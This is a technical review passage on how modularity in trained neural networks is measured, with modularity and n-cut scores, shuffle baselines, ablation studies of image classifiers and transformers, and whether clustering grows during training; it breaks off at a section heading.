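# Modularity in trained neural networks: how it is measured, whether it grows during training, and whether it says anything about integration

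## What it means to call a trained network modular

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts whose members are more closely related to each other than to the rest of the system. In an artificial neural network, these parts are groups of units, the network's small computing elements. A group may count as a module because its units connect tightly to one another, respond alike, or serve the same function. These criteria can pick out different groups in the same network. Sun and Guyon's survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) found no universally agreed definition, only the shared idea that a modular thing breaks down into sub-units.

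Much of the interest in modules comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained network. As Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, researchers can study a modular system one module at a time and then combine their findings. Neuroscientists want to know why the human brain has distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, thinking about other people's minds and thinking about physical objects. Intelligence may require this division, or biology may have happened to produce it, perhaps because neural activity uses energy. Training an ordinary language model does not penalise active neurons, so Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use such models as a second case to compare with the brain.

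The first question is whether modularity grows as a network trains, is present from the start, or results from the method of measurement. The second is whether measures of modularity track integration, the degree to which a system's parts jointly carry information or influence that they lack separately. Integration is central to several theories of consciousness, but each defines it differently. These definitions need to be compared with those of modularity before concluding that a network divided into separate groups is poorly integrated, even if the words suggest it.

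### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. One of the networks that Filan and colleagues studied classifies 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. It has 784 input units, four layers of 256 units each and ten output units, one per digit. With about 400,000 weights, it is tiny by current standards.

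A unit is any element whose activity a researcher can record. It can be a single neuron, but in an image network it is often a channel, a filter applied across the whole picture, and in a language model it may be an attention head, which moves information from one word to another.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong its outputs were, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Researchers can apply the same measurement to early and late checkpoints to see what changed. The simplest comparison is between the network before training and the network after.

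The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. For each input, the activations across a layer form a pattern, which in the digit network is a list of 256 numbers. This list is the layer's representation of the input, and it is learned because training set the weights that produce it. We can treat each list as a point in 256-dimensional space and examine how the points for different inputs are arranged. This arrangement has its own measures, such as effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the patterns actually use.

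### Four things that share the name

The most literal way to look for modules is in the weights. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as lines between them, and search for groups of units with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Filan and colleagues do this using the absolute value of each weight, so a connection that strongly suppresses a unit counts as much as one that strongly excites it. The clustering uses only the trained weights and no input data.

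Other researchers look for units that respond alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measure how similar each pair of units in a layer is, then cluster the units by similarity. In the simplest version, similarity is how closely two units' activations rise and fall together over a set of test images. Units can respond alike without being connected, and in an ordinary layered network, units in the same layer are never connected to each other. The clusters of Filan and colleagues span layers, while those of Lange and colleagues each sit within one, so the two methods could not return the same groups even if their findings about the network were fully consistent.

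A functional module is a group of units that a network needs for one task and not for others. The usual test is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces the activity of chosen units and records what the network can no longer do. The researcher can set the activations to zero, set them to their average, or overwrite them with the values they would have had on a slightly different problem. Han and colleagues mainly use the last method and report similar results with the other two. The strongest result from such a test is a double dissociation, in which removing group A worsens performance on task A but not task B, and removing group B does the reverse. Neuroscientists took this standard from the study of brain damage. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because task A may simply be more easily disrupted by any damage.

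*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) also defines modules by function, but as sets of weights. The method freezes a trained network, then trains a mask that removes as many weights as possible while the network still performs one chosen task. The remaining weights are the module for that task. The paper uses weights rather than units because a unit may do little more than pass signals along. Two computations can send their results through the same unit while using entirely different weights, and a method that clusters units would count this as sharing.

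Finally, engineers build some modules in by design. A mixture-of-experts model contains separate sub-networks and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. These divisions exist before training begins, so they are not evidence about what training does and fall outside the question. They can still distort measurements of modularity. Filan and colleagues found that Inception-V3, an image network designed with parallel branches, scored as quite strongly clustered, and they attributed this to the architecture.

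### Two scores for a division into groups

We can measure how modular a graph is with a number. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, which in the simplest case is 1 if they connect and 0 if they do not. The degree of a unit, $k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, is its total connection weight. Let $m$ be the total connection weight in the network. Each connection counts toward the degrees of the two units it joins, so the degrees add up to $2m$.

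It is tempting to look for the division with the fewest connections between groups. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails. The best division by that standard puts every unit in one group and none in the other, and if one forbids this, the winner is often a single unit split off from all the rest. His remedy is to look for fewer connections between groups than one would expect by chance. The modularity score $Q$, as Newman (2013) defines it in *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning*, is the fraction of connections that fall within groups minus the expected fraction:

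$$Q = \sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{2m} - \frac{k_i}{2m}\cdot\frac{k_j}{2m}\right)$$

The sum takes each pair in both orders and also pairs each unit with itself. The first term is the share of the network's weight that lies between $i$ and $j$. The second is the share one would expect there after rewiring the network at random while leaving every unit's degree as it was. Adding up group by group gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

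$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{\kappa_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $w_c$ is the connection weight inside group $c$ and $\kappa_c$ is the sum of its members' degrees.

The second score, the normalised cut or n-cut, adds up over the groups the share of each group's connection weight that leaves it. For groups $X_1$ to $X_g$,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{c=1}^{g}\frac{W(X_c,\bar{X}_c)}{\text{vol}(X_c)}$$

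where $W(X_c,\bar{X}_c)$ is the weight running from the group to everything outside it and $\text{vol}(X_c)$ is the same sum of degrees as $\kappa_c$. A high $Q$ means a modular division and so does a low n-cut, which is easy to forget when reading results side by side.

Take six units in two triangles, with one extra connection joining a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. There are seven connections, so $m = 7$ and the degrees add up to 14. Each triangle has two corners of degree 2 and one of degree 3, which makes 7. If the triangles are the groups, each holds 3 of the 7 connections, and the expected share for each is $(7/14)^2 = 1/4$. So

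$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.357$$

For the n-cut, one connection leaves each triangle, out of a volume of 7:

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{7} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.286$$

Putting all six units of the same graph in one group lowers $Q$ to exactly zero. Splitting off one of the degree-2 corners and leaving the other five units together lowers $Q$ further, to about −0.04, and raises the n-cut to about 1.17. A negative $Q$ means that the groups contain less connection weight than expected by chance.

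Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick a group at random and then one of the connection ends attached to its members, favoring heavier connections, the chance that the connection leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For the triangles, this is one in seven. Authors scale the score differently, so the same two triangles can get different values. Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) includes an extra factor of one half in the formula, which turns 0.286 into 0.143. Newman divides the weight between two groups by the product of their volumes, which gives 1/49, or about 0.02.

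The two scores are closely related. For two groups of equal volume, $Q = (1 - \text{n-cut})/2$, as in the triangle example. For two groups in general, Newman shows that the standard fast method for maximising $Q$ can be made identical to the standard fast method for minimising the n-cut. Fast methods are necessary because finding the best division exactly is computationally intractable for all but small networks. A published score is therefore for the best division an algorithm found, and a better one may exist.

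### Why a raw score means little

Whether 0.357 is a high value of $Q$ depends on what the score could have been. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that the maximum for $g$ groups of equal size is $1 - 1/g$, so two groups can never score above 0.5, while ten can reach 0.9. A graph with no modules in any ordinary sense can also score high. For example, a plain ring of 100 units, each connected only to its two neighbours, has no natural place to cut it. If it is divided into ten arcs of ten units, 90 of the 100 connections fall inside arcs and the expected share is 0.1, so $Q$ is 0.8, more than twice the score of the two triangles. This can happen because the chance term in the formula corrects for the degrees of the units in one given division, but not for the algorithm's search through an enormous number of divisions for the one that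 scores best.

The n-cut has the same problem, and it also depends on how many groups the researcher chooses. Filan and colleagues trained networks on digits and pruned them by deleting 90 per cent of the weights. The average n-cut was 2.00 with four groups, 4.56 with seven and 7.14 with ten. Some networks scored near zero only because the algorithm had found a few small groups of neurons that were effectively disconnected from the rest. The team discarded those runs and trained again, because such groups don't show how most of the network is organised.

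So a score needs a baseline, meaning a network or group that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. Researchers use three baselines.

The obvious baseline is the untrained network, with the same architecture and its initial random weights, because it shows how much of the score was there before any learning. Filan and colleagues' digit networks, divided into 12 groups, have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. If connection weight were independent of the groups, eleven twelfths of it would leave each group and the n-cut would be 11. The untrained networks are only slightly below that, so they start with little group structure. Lange and colleagues also ran their whole analysis on 500 untrained networks.

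A difference from the untrained network shows that training changed the score, but the change may come only from the mix of weights. Training typically leaves some weights large and many close to zero, and any such unevenness makes a graph easier to cut. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffle the trained weights within each layer and compute the n-cut again. For the simple layered networks, they do this 50 times and compare the real network with the shuffled ones. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 has a p-value just under 0.02. They call a fall in the n-cut itself absolute clusterability and a lower n-cut than the shuffled networks relative clusterability. A network can have one without the other. Relative clusterability is better evidence of organisation because the shuffled networks have the same weights and differ only in how they are arranged.

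Functional groups need a different baseline, which is the overlap expected by chance. A researcher finds the units that matter for task A and those that matter for task B and reports how many they share. Han and colleagues take the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. In a model with a million neurons, two groups of that size, 1,000 neurons each, would share one neuron on average if drawn at random. Near-zero overlap between unrelated tasks is therefore not evidence of specialisation by itself. The evidence has to be that related tasks share many more neurons than that. The baseline also has to account for where the important neurons lie. If those for both tasks lie in the same fifth of the network, the expected overlap rises from one neuron to five, even without any shared function.

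The measured overlap between two tasks also depends on the choice of measure. Csordás and colleagues divide the number of shared weights by the number used in at least one of the tasks, and also by the number used in the task that uses fewer. In one of their networks, multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the first measure would have been only about 0.26, while the second would have been 1.

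### Why one kind of module need not imply another

Much of the interest in weight clusters comes from the hope that they are also functional modules. Béna and Goodman tested this link by building networks with a known amount of structural modularity. Each network had two sub-networks of 100 neurons, and each sub-network saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity. The sub-networks need to exchange only one bit to solve this task, so each can specialise in its own digit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the sub-networks, from one in each direction up to all 10,000. To measure specialisation, they retrained a narrow readout to see which digit each sub-network could identify, determined which sub-network held the weights needed for each digit, and checked which digit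 each sub-network's activity followed.

All three measures of specialisation rose with $Q$, but mostly at high values. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation appeared only above a $Q$ of 0.49, where the maximum is 0.5. By the researchers' formula, a $Q$ of 0.49 corresponds to about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The weight measure began to rise sooner but stayed modest until about 0.4. A network with a $Q$ of 0.35, almost the same as that of the two triangles, could have little or no functional specialisation. These were small networks on an artificial task, and the researchers imposed their structure. Clusters that form by themselves in training might follow function more closely. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly high $Q$ is not enough to establish that the parts of a network do different jobs.

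Units that respond alike do not necessarily form a module either. When Lange and colleagues trained networks with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, $Q$ rose sharply because units became near-copies of one another. These copies cluster together in the table of similarities, but, as Lange and colleagues admit, such a cluster has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module. They also warn that the chance term in $Q$ comes from the theory of random graphs and is not obviously right for similarities between units. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) points out that even building separate modules into the architecture does not guarantee that they will take on meaningful functional roles.

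A network's tasks can also be partly separable even when most of its units contribute to all of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) on 11 small cognitive tasks. In one type of network, they could find no set of units whose removal harmed one of two unrelated tasks and spared the other, and the units scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. When they instead ablated directions (weighted combinations of many units), the index rose to as much as 0.47. The two tasks were partly separable, although most units contributed to both to a similar degree. Someone who tested only whole units would have concluded that this network was not modular.

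The kinds of modularity can also develop at different times, so claims about growth depend on which kind is measured. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) followed recurrent networks through training on a working-memory task and computed one $Q$ from the correlations between units and another from the weights. In the ten of the twenty runs that ended up clearly differentiated, the correlation score rose sharply within the first 300 training steps and the weight score climbed more slowly, so a checkpoint at step 300 would show much of the growth in the first score but little of the growth in the second.

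## The view that training makes weights more clustered

The claim that training makes a network's weights more clustered began with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a study of small image classifiers. The same group replaced it the next year with two papers. Filan and colleagues extended the measurements to larger networks. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the clusters matter to what a network does. The group first guessed that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. Units working on one part of a problem would then need strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest.

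The evidence for this view is absolute clusterability (a lower n-cut than before training) and relative clusterability (a lower n-cut than copies of the network with shuffled weights). Many of the networks below have only one.

### From weights to clusters

Filan and colleagues turn the weights into a graph and divide it into 12 groups by spectral clustering, a fast approximate method for finding a low n-cut. The method assigns a number $u_i$ to every unit so that strongly connected units get similar numbers. More exactly, it looks for assignments that make

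$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i k_i\,u_i^2}$$

as small as possible, where $A_{ij}$ is the connection weight and $k_i$ the degree, as before. The solutions are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. Giving every unit the same number makes the expression zero, which is no help, so the algorithm takes the 12 best independent solutions. Each unit then has 12 numbers, which serve as its coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means sorts the resulting points into 12 groups. If a network consisted of 12 disconnected pieces, all the units in a piece would land on the same point and the n-cut would be zero, against about 11 for groups that ignore the weights.

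In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, and the researchers add up the absolute values of those weights. They leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end.

Computing relative clusterability involves clustering each of the 50 shuffled copies from scratch. Shuffling destroys an arrangement of weights that can affect performance as well as the score. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), the benefit of pretraining on two tasks, one of them addition, was highly sensitive to the same kind of shuffling.

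One weakness of the n-cut is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. If a unit's activation function only replaces negative totals with zero, doubling all the unit's incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes the weights in the graph and may make the graph easier or harder to cut. Filan and colleagues correct for this when they train networks specifically to be clustered, but their main measurements use the trained weights without this correction.

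### What training and pruning do to the score

The main experiments use the digit network described earlier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The researchers trained five copies in each condition for 20 epochs and scored them, then trained them for another 20 epochs while pruning 90 per cent of the weights and scored them again. They included pruning because pressure to limit the number of connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology.

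The table gives the average n-cuts that Filan and colleagues report for these networks and for two kinds of convolutional network. The smaller kind has three convolutional layers. The larger kind belongs to the VGG family of deep image networks and classifies CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. A lower n-cut means more clustering.

| Network and training | Untrained | Trained | Shuffled copies | Lower than all 50 shuffles |
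|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, plain | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout and pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, plain | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
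| Small convolutional, digits, dropout and pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, plain | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The MLPs support the claim most strongly. In all four conditions, they are more clustered than untrained networks and all of their own shuffled copies. The same holds for MLPs trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

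The increase in clustering is modest. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that goes outside the group. This share is about 86 per cent in an untrained MLP, 84 per cent in one trained without dropout or pruning, and 70 per cent in one trained with both. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

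Much of the fall after pruning also comes from having fewer weights rather than from how training arranged them. The plain MLP scores about 10.3 before training and 8.88 after pruning. Shuffled copies of the pruned network score 9.18, so the arrangement of the weights accounts for about one fifth of the fall. With dropout, it accounts for nearly half.

Networks trained with dropout were consistently more clustered than those trained without it, which surprised the researchers. Dropout switches units off during training, so a unit that relied on only a few others would often lose its input. One would therefore expect each unit to spread its weight over many others, which should make the network harder to divide. One possible reason for the greater clustering is the near-copies of units that Lange and colleagues found in networks trained with dropout.

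Pruning could also produce clusters because of which connections it deletes. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights and left the pattern of connections alone. In the networks they plot, the trained weights were still more clustered than the shuffled copies. The full tables in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four groups and 320 shuffles, are more mixed. On digits without dropout, 7 of 10 networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. On clothing pictures without dropout, none of the ten did, although all had passed the ordinary shuffle test.

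Filan and colleagues describe the effects of two common training penalties on clustering as irregular. $L_1$ regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights and $L_2$ regularisation the sum of their squares, and both push weights towards zero. Pruned digit MLPs trained with the $L_1$ penalty scored 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72, so the trained networks were far less clustered than chance. Before pruning, the small convolutional networks trained with the $L_2$ penalty were more clustered than their shuffled copies, scoring 8.05 against 10.25, but pruning raised their score to 10.75.

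### Convolutional networks

The small convolutional networks are slightly more clustered after training than before, but no more than would be expected from their distribution of weights. After pruning, they are less clustered than copies with shuffled weights.

Filan and colleagues conclude that unpruned VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are no more clustered than at initialisation, although the average n-cut depends on the training recipe. It is above the untrained range with dropout, a little below it with plain training, and well below it, at 5.29, with the $L_1$ penalty. Of the 25 unpruned networks across all five recipes, only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The plain VGGs average 8.19, against 3.82 for their shuffles. This is probably because training leaves a few very heavy connections that share the same channels. Shuffling scatters them, and a pair of channels joined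 by one heavy connection is easy to split off from the rest.

VGGs trained with both dropout and pruning are clustered in both senses, by a wider margin than any MLP in the table. Adding the $L_2$ penalty to dropout gives much the same result: 4 of 5 networks scored below all their shuffled versions. The researchers note that dropout, unlike pruning, is standard practice for such networks.

They also scored six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99. This is the best evidence that clustering is not confined to toy networks, and it involves no pruning by the researchers. The margins are small, though. VGG-16 scored 7.80 against an average of 8.21 for its shuffles, about 5 per cent lower, and ResNet-50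 scored 4.125 against 4.185, less than 2 per cent lower. ResNet-50's shuffles varied so little that even this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the comparison was with shuffled copies rather than untrained networks, it supports the view that the weights are organised but does not measure whether clustering grew during training.

### Whether the clustering comes from learning

Unlike an untrained network, a trained one has gone through many thousands of weight updates and has learned something. Perhaps the updates alone produce clusters. To separate the effect of the updates from the effect of learning, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels from 0 to 9.

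With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and their accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, the level of guessing. Their n-cut before pruning averaged 10.29 without dropout and 10.27 with it, within the range for untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to about 9.3, the same as the shuffled copies. Extending the training from 20 epochs to 1,000 changed neither the accuracy nor the n-cut, so updating the weights is not enough to make them more clustered.

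The researchers then cut the dataset to 3,000 random images, which the networks could memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout reached 100 per cent accuracy. Their n-cut averaged 10.09 before pruning, just below the untrained range. After pruning it was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles, and all ten networks were below every shuffle. Networks trained with dropout mostly failed to memorise the images, averaging 21 per cent accuracy, and only six of ten passed the shuffle test. Dropout otherwise increases clustering, but it did not do so where it interfered with learning.

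This is the most direct evidence that clustering grows with learning, but it also counts against the group's guess about why. Networks that memorised random labels ended up as clustered as those that learned to read digits, even though random labels offer no natural sub-problems to divide among a network's parts. Training on a mixture of two datasets, which does offer a natural division, gave ambiguous results.

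The growth in clustering before pruning also depends on the number of groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* ran the same memorisation test with four groups instead of 12. Untrained networks then have n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, and the unpruned memorisers averaged 2.46, so they were if anything slightly less clustered than before training. Plain digit MLPs before pruning had n-cuts between 2.42 and 2.47, and only 1 of 10 had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles, whereas all five did with 12 groups. After pruning, the results with four and 12 groups agree. With two groups, no digit or clothing network passed the shuffle test even after pruning.

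The same paper contains the clearest counterexample to the claim, in MLPs trained on shrunken grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without dropout, only 1 of 10 pruned networks was more clustered than all 320 shuffles, and 5 of 10 were less clustered than every shuffle. Before pruning, all ten were less clustered than every shuffle. Poor learning does not seem to explain this. These networks classified only 42 per cent of new images correctly, but networks trained with dropout did no better on new images and worse on the training images, and 9 of 10 were more clustered than every shuffle. Filan and colleagues conclude in 2021 that MLPs trained on image classification without $L_1$ or $L_2$ penalties are reliably clustered. That holds for the digits and clothing they tested, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest it does not hold for image classification in general.

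In these experiments, the researchers scored networks only at initialisation, just before pruning and at the end, so an n-cut that fell early and rose again would look the same as one that fell steadily. Settling whether clustering grows with learning would require scoring unpruned networks at many checkpoints, with several numbers of groups and fresh shuffles at each, to see whether the n-cut falls as accuracy rises.

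### Two pictures side by side

If clusters reflect a division of labour, a task that splits in two should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built such a task by putting a picture of a digit in each half of an image. In the "halves-diff" version, the digits are independent and the network must give their sum modulo 10, so the answer for a 7 beside a 6 is 3. A network would benefit from processing each half separately and combining the results late. In the "halves-same" version, both halves show the same digit and the network only has to name it, so there is less reason to process the halves separately.

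After pruning, the halves-diff networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and the halves-same networks had 8.92 against 9.04. All five halves-diff networks and three of the halves-same networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. With clothing pictures, the difference between the two versions was much smaller, and the halves-same networks had the lower n-cut. The researchers conclude that the divided task increases relative clusterability but not absolute clusterability. A similar task for convolutional networks, with the two pictures in separate input channels, gave weak results. Before pruning, 4 of 10 networks trained on different pictures passed the shuffle test, and none did afterward.

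In MLPs trained on the halves-diff digits, Hod and colleagues correlated each first-layer unit's activity with the brightness of every pixel and combined the results within each cluster. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the picture, and random sets of the same number of units did so much less. Clustering by weights alone had therefore recovered the division of the task. This is the best match between weight clusters and function in the group's work, though the researchers designed the task to produce it and offer it only as an illustration.

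### Whether weight clusters do anything

Ordinary tasks have no known division to recover, so the group turned to ablation. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* made the first attempt, using one clothing classifier trained with dropout and pruning and divided into ten clusters. The researchers split each cluster by layer and disabled each part separately. Disabling one part, which held a quarter of the first layer's units, lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, while disabling random sets of the same size lowered it by about 0.4 on average. Nine of the 24 parts counted as important, meaning that each made up at least 5 per cent of its layer, lowered accuracy by more than one point when disabled, and did more damage than any of the 100 random sets.

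Hod and colleagues extended this to several kinds of network, comparing each single-layer part of a cluster with 19 random sets from the same layer. They summarized the results with two measures, which often disagree. The Fisher statistic averages $-\log p$ over the clusters, where $p$ is a cluster's rank among the random sets, expressed as a fraction. It is about 0.98 if clusters are no different from random sets, and it rises when unusually many of them rank near the top. The effect measure compares the damage from a cluster with the average damage from the random sets, and equals 1 when they match.

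Weight clusters were important in nearly every network by the Fisher statistic, which reached 2.13 in the digit MLPs and 2.54 in VGG-16. The effect measure was much less consistent. It was 1.2 in VGG-16, which means that removing a cluster did about one and a half times as much damage as removing a random set of units. In the CIFAR-10 VGGs it was 0.68, or about half as much damage as a random set. Clustering by weights therefore finds some groups that matter a lot, but in some networks the typical cluster matters less than units chosen at random.

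The second property they tested was coherence, meaning that the units in a cluster respond to related things. For each cluster, they used an optimiser to create an image that excited all its units as strongly as possible. In the ImageNet VGGs, these images excited the weight clusters up to about a fifth more than equivalent images excited random sets of units, but the small convolutional networks showed no significant difference. The clusters showed almost no coherence by class. Disabling a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than disabling a random set did, so the clusters are not modules for recognising particular classes, such as threes or shoes. They may detect features that many classes share, but the tests do not identify what any cluster computes.

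Redundancy could complicate these results, because a group of near-copies would be coherent and might also be important. Hod and colleagues reply that clusters based on correlated activity should pick up near-copies more easily than clusters based on weights, yet did not reliably score higher. This reply is reasonable for importance, but it fails for coherence in the CIFAR-10 VGGs, which they trained with dropout. In those networks, the correlation clusters had effect measures of 1.33 and 1.38, compared with 0.87 and 1.01 for the weight clusters, which is the pattern near-copies would produce.

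### The same question in transformers

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Filan and colleagues leave other domains open. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, also works from weights alone, but in language models. Attention heads in a transformer do not connect to each other directly. Each adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and later heads read from it. Wang measures how well the directions in which one head writes line up with the directions from which another reads:

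$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the first head writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the second reads, and the bars measure the overall size of a matrix. Rotating either side at random gives an average $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the list, 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Like shuffling, the rotation keeps the strength of the weights and destroys their arrangement.

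In a randomly initialised model, head pairs are aligned at about this chance level. In the trained models, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs are far from it, some much more aligned and others much less. The aligned heads form communities, and one of these contains all five known induction heads, which let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ablating that community removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy from its context. This is a much closer link between a weight cluster and a specific function than Hod and colleagues found in image networks.

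Wang also followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, through training. The most strongly coupled pairs of heads appeared within the first thousand steps. This shows when the coupling appeared, which the image studies do not, but it concerns pairs of heads rather than communities. A graph can gain strong connections without becoming easier to divide into communities.

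## The view that language models develop specialised groups of neurons

In image networks, weight clusters were only loosely connected to function. The case is stronger for language models, where researchers start from function by finding the neurons that matter for a task and then checking whether the same neurons matter for related tasks. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) did this for two transformers and followed the groups of neurons through training.

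### Sorting neurons into experts

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, a small two-layer network that processes one word at a time. These networks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, the output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_i^{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, $w_i^{\text{in}}$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ is what the neuron adds to the output when it responds. Because the neurons' contributions are added together, researchers can group the neurons in any way without changing what the network computes.

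Zhang and colleagues used two models. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, so its designers had already divided its neurons into experts, 16 per layer in this version. T5 is an ordinary transformer without this division, so the researchers sorted its neurons into 16 groups per layer with an existing method based on correlations among neurons. T5 is the more informative case because nothing in its design favours these groups.

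The researchers wrote 576 small yes-or-no tests to find out what each neuron does. In 529 of them, the task is to tell which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Another 39 involve judging whether a statement of fact is true, and the other eight come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the neuron's highest activation on any word. They then measured how well this predicted the right answer, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). For each test, they counted the top 1 per cent of neurons in a layer as specialists.

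In untrained networks, two tests shared about 1 per cent of their specialists, the chance level. In trained networks, tests of the same kind shared many more specialists than tests of different kinds. The separation was incomplete, because the fact tests and the language tasks also shared more specialists than expected by chance.

The next step was to check whether specialists gather in particular groups, or experts. An expert counts as functional if it holds so many specialists for one kind of test that random placement would produce as many less than once in a thousand times. The table shows the percentage of experts that were functional.

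| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, trained | By correlation | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch, untrained | Random | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Switch, trained | Random | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch, trained | Its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

A quarter of the random groups of neurons in the trained T5 pass the test for specialising in word senses. The same neurons are specialists for many word-sense tests, so a random group containing a few of them will pass. The fair comparison is therefore between random and correlation-based groups in the trained model, where the gap is small for word senses and large for language tasks. The grouping method may account for part of this gap. Neurons with correlated activity tend to predict the same answers, so grouping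 them by correlation should gather specialists to some extent in any network. Grouping the neurons of an untrained T5 in the same way would show the size of this effect, but the published comparison does not include this control.

To disrupt the groups, the researchers divided T5's layers more finely, into 96 experts each, and added random noise to the experts in the last four layers that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Disrupting about 3 per cent of the model's experts lowered accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to the level of guessing. Above 6 per cent, it did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually chosen specialised neurons. It also harmed performance on five tasks that had not been used to choose the experts. These groups therefore matter a great deal for language tasks in general, but the experiment does not show a dissociation, because the researchers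 did not test whether the model retained word senses or facts. The effect was slight in Switch Transformer, which, after further training on seven tasks, averaged 74.5 per cent using only its functional experts and 72.8 per cent using only others.

A specialist in this sense is a neuron whose activity predicts an answer, though the network may be able to produce that answer without it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes Le and Li's finding that, in multilingual models, intervening directly on neurons strongly selective for one language had almost no language-specific effect.

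### What the checkpoints showed

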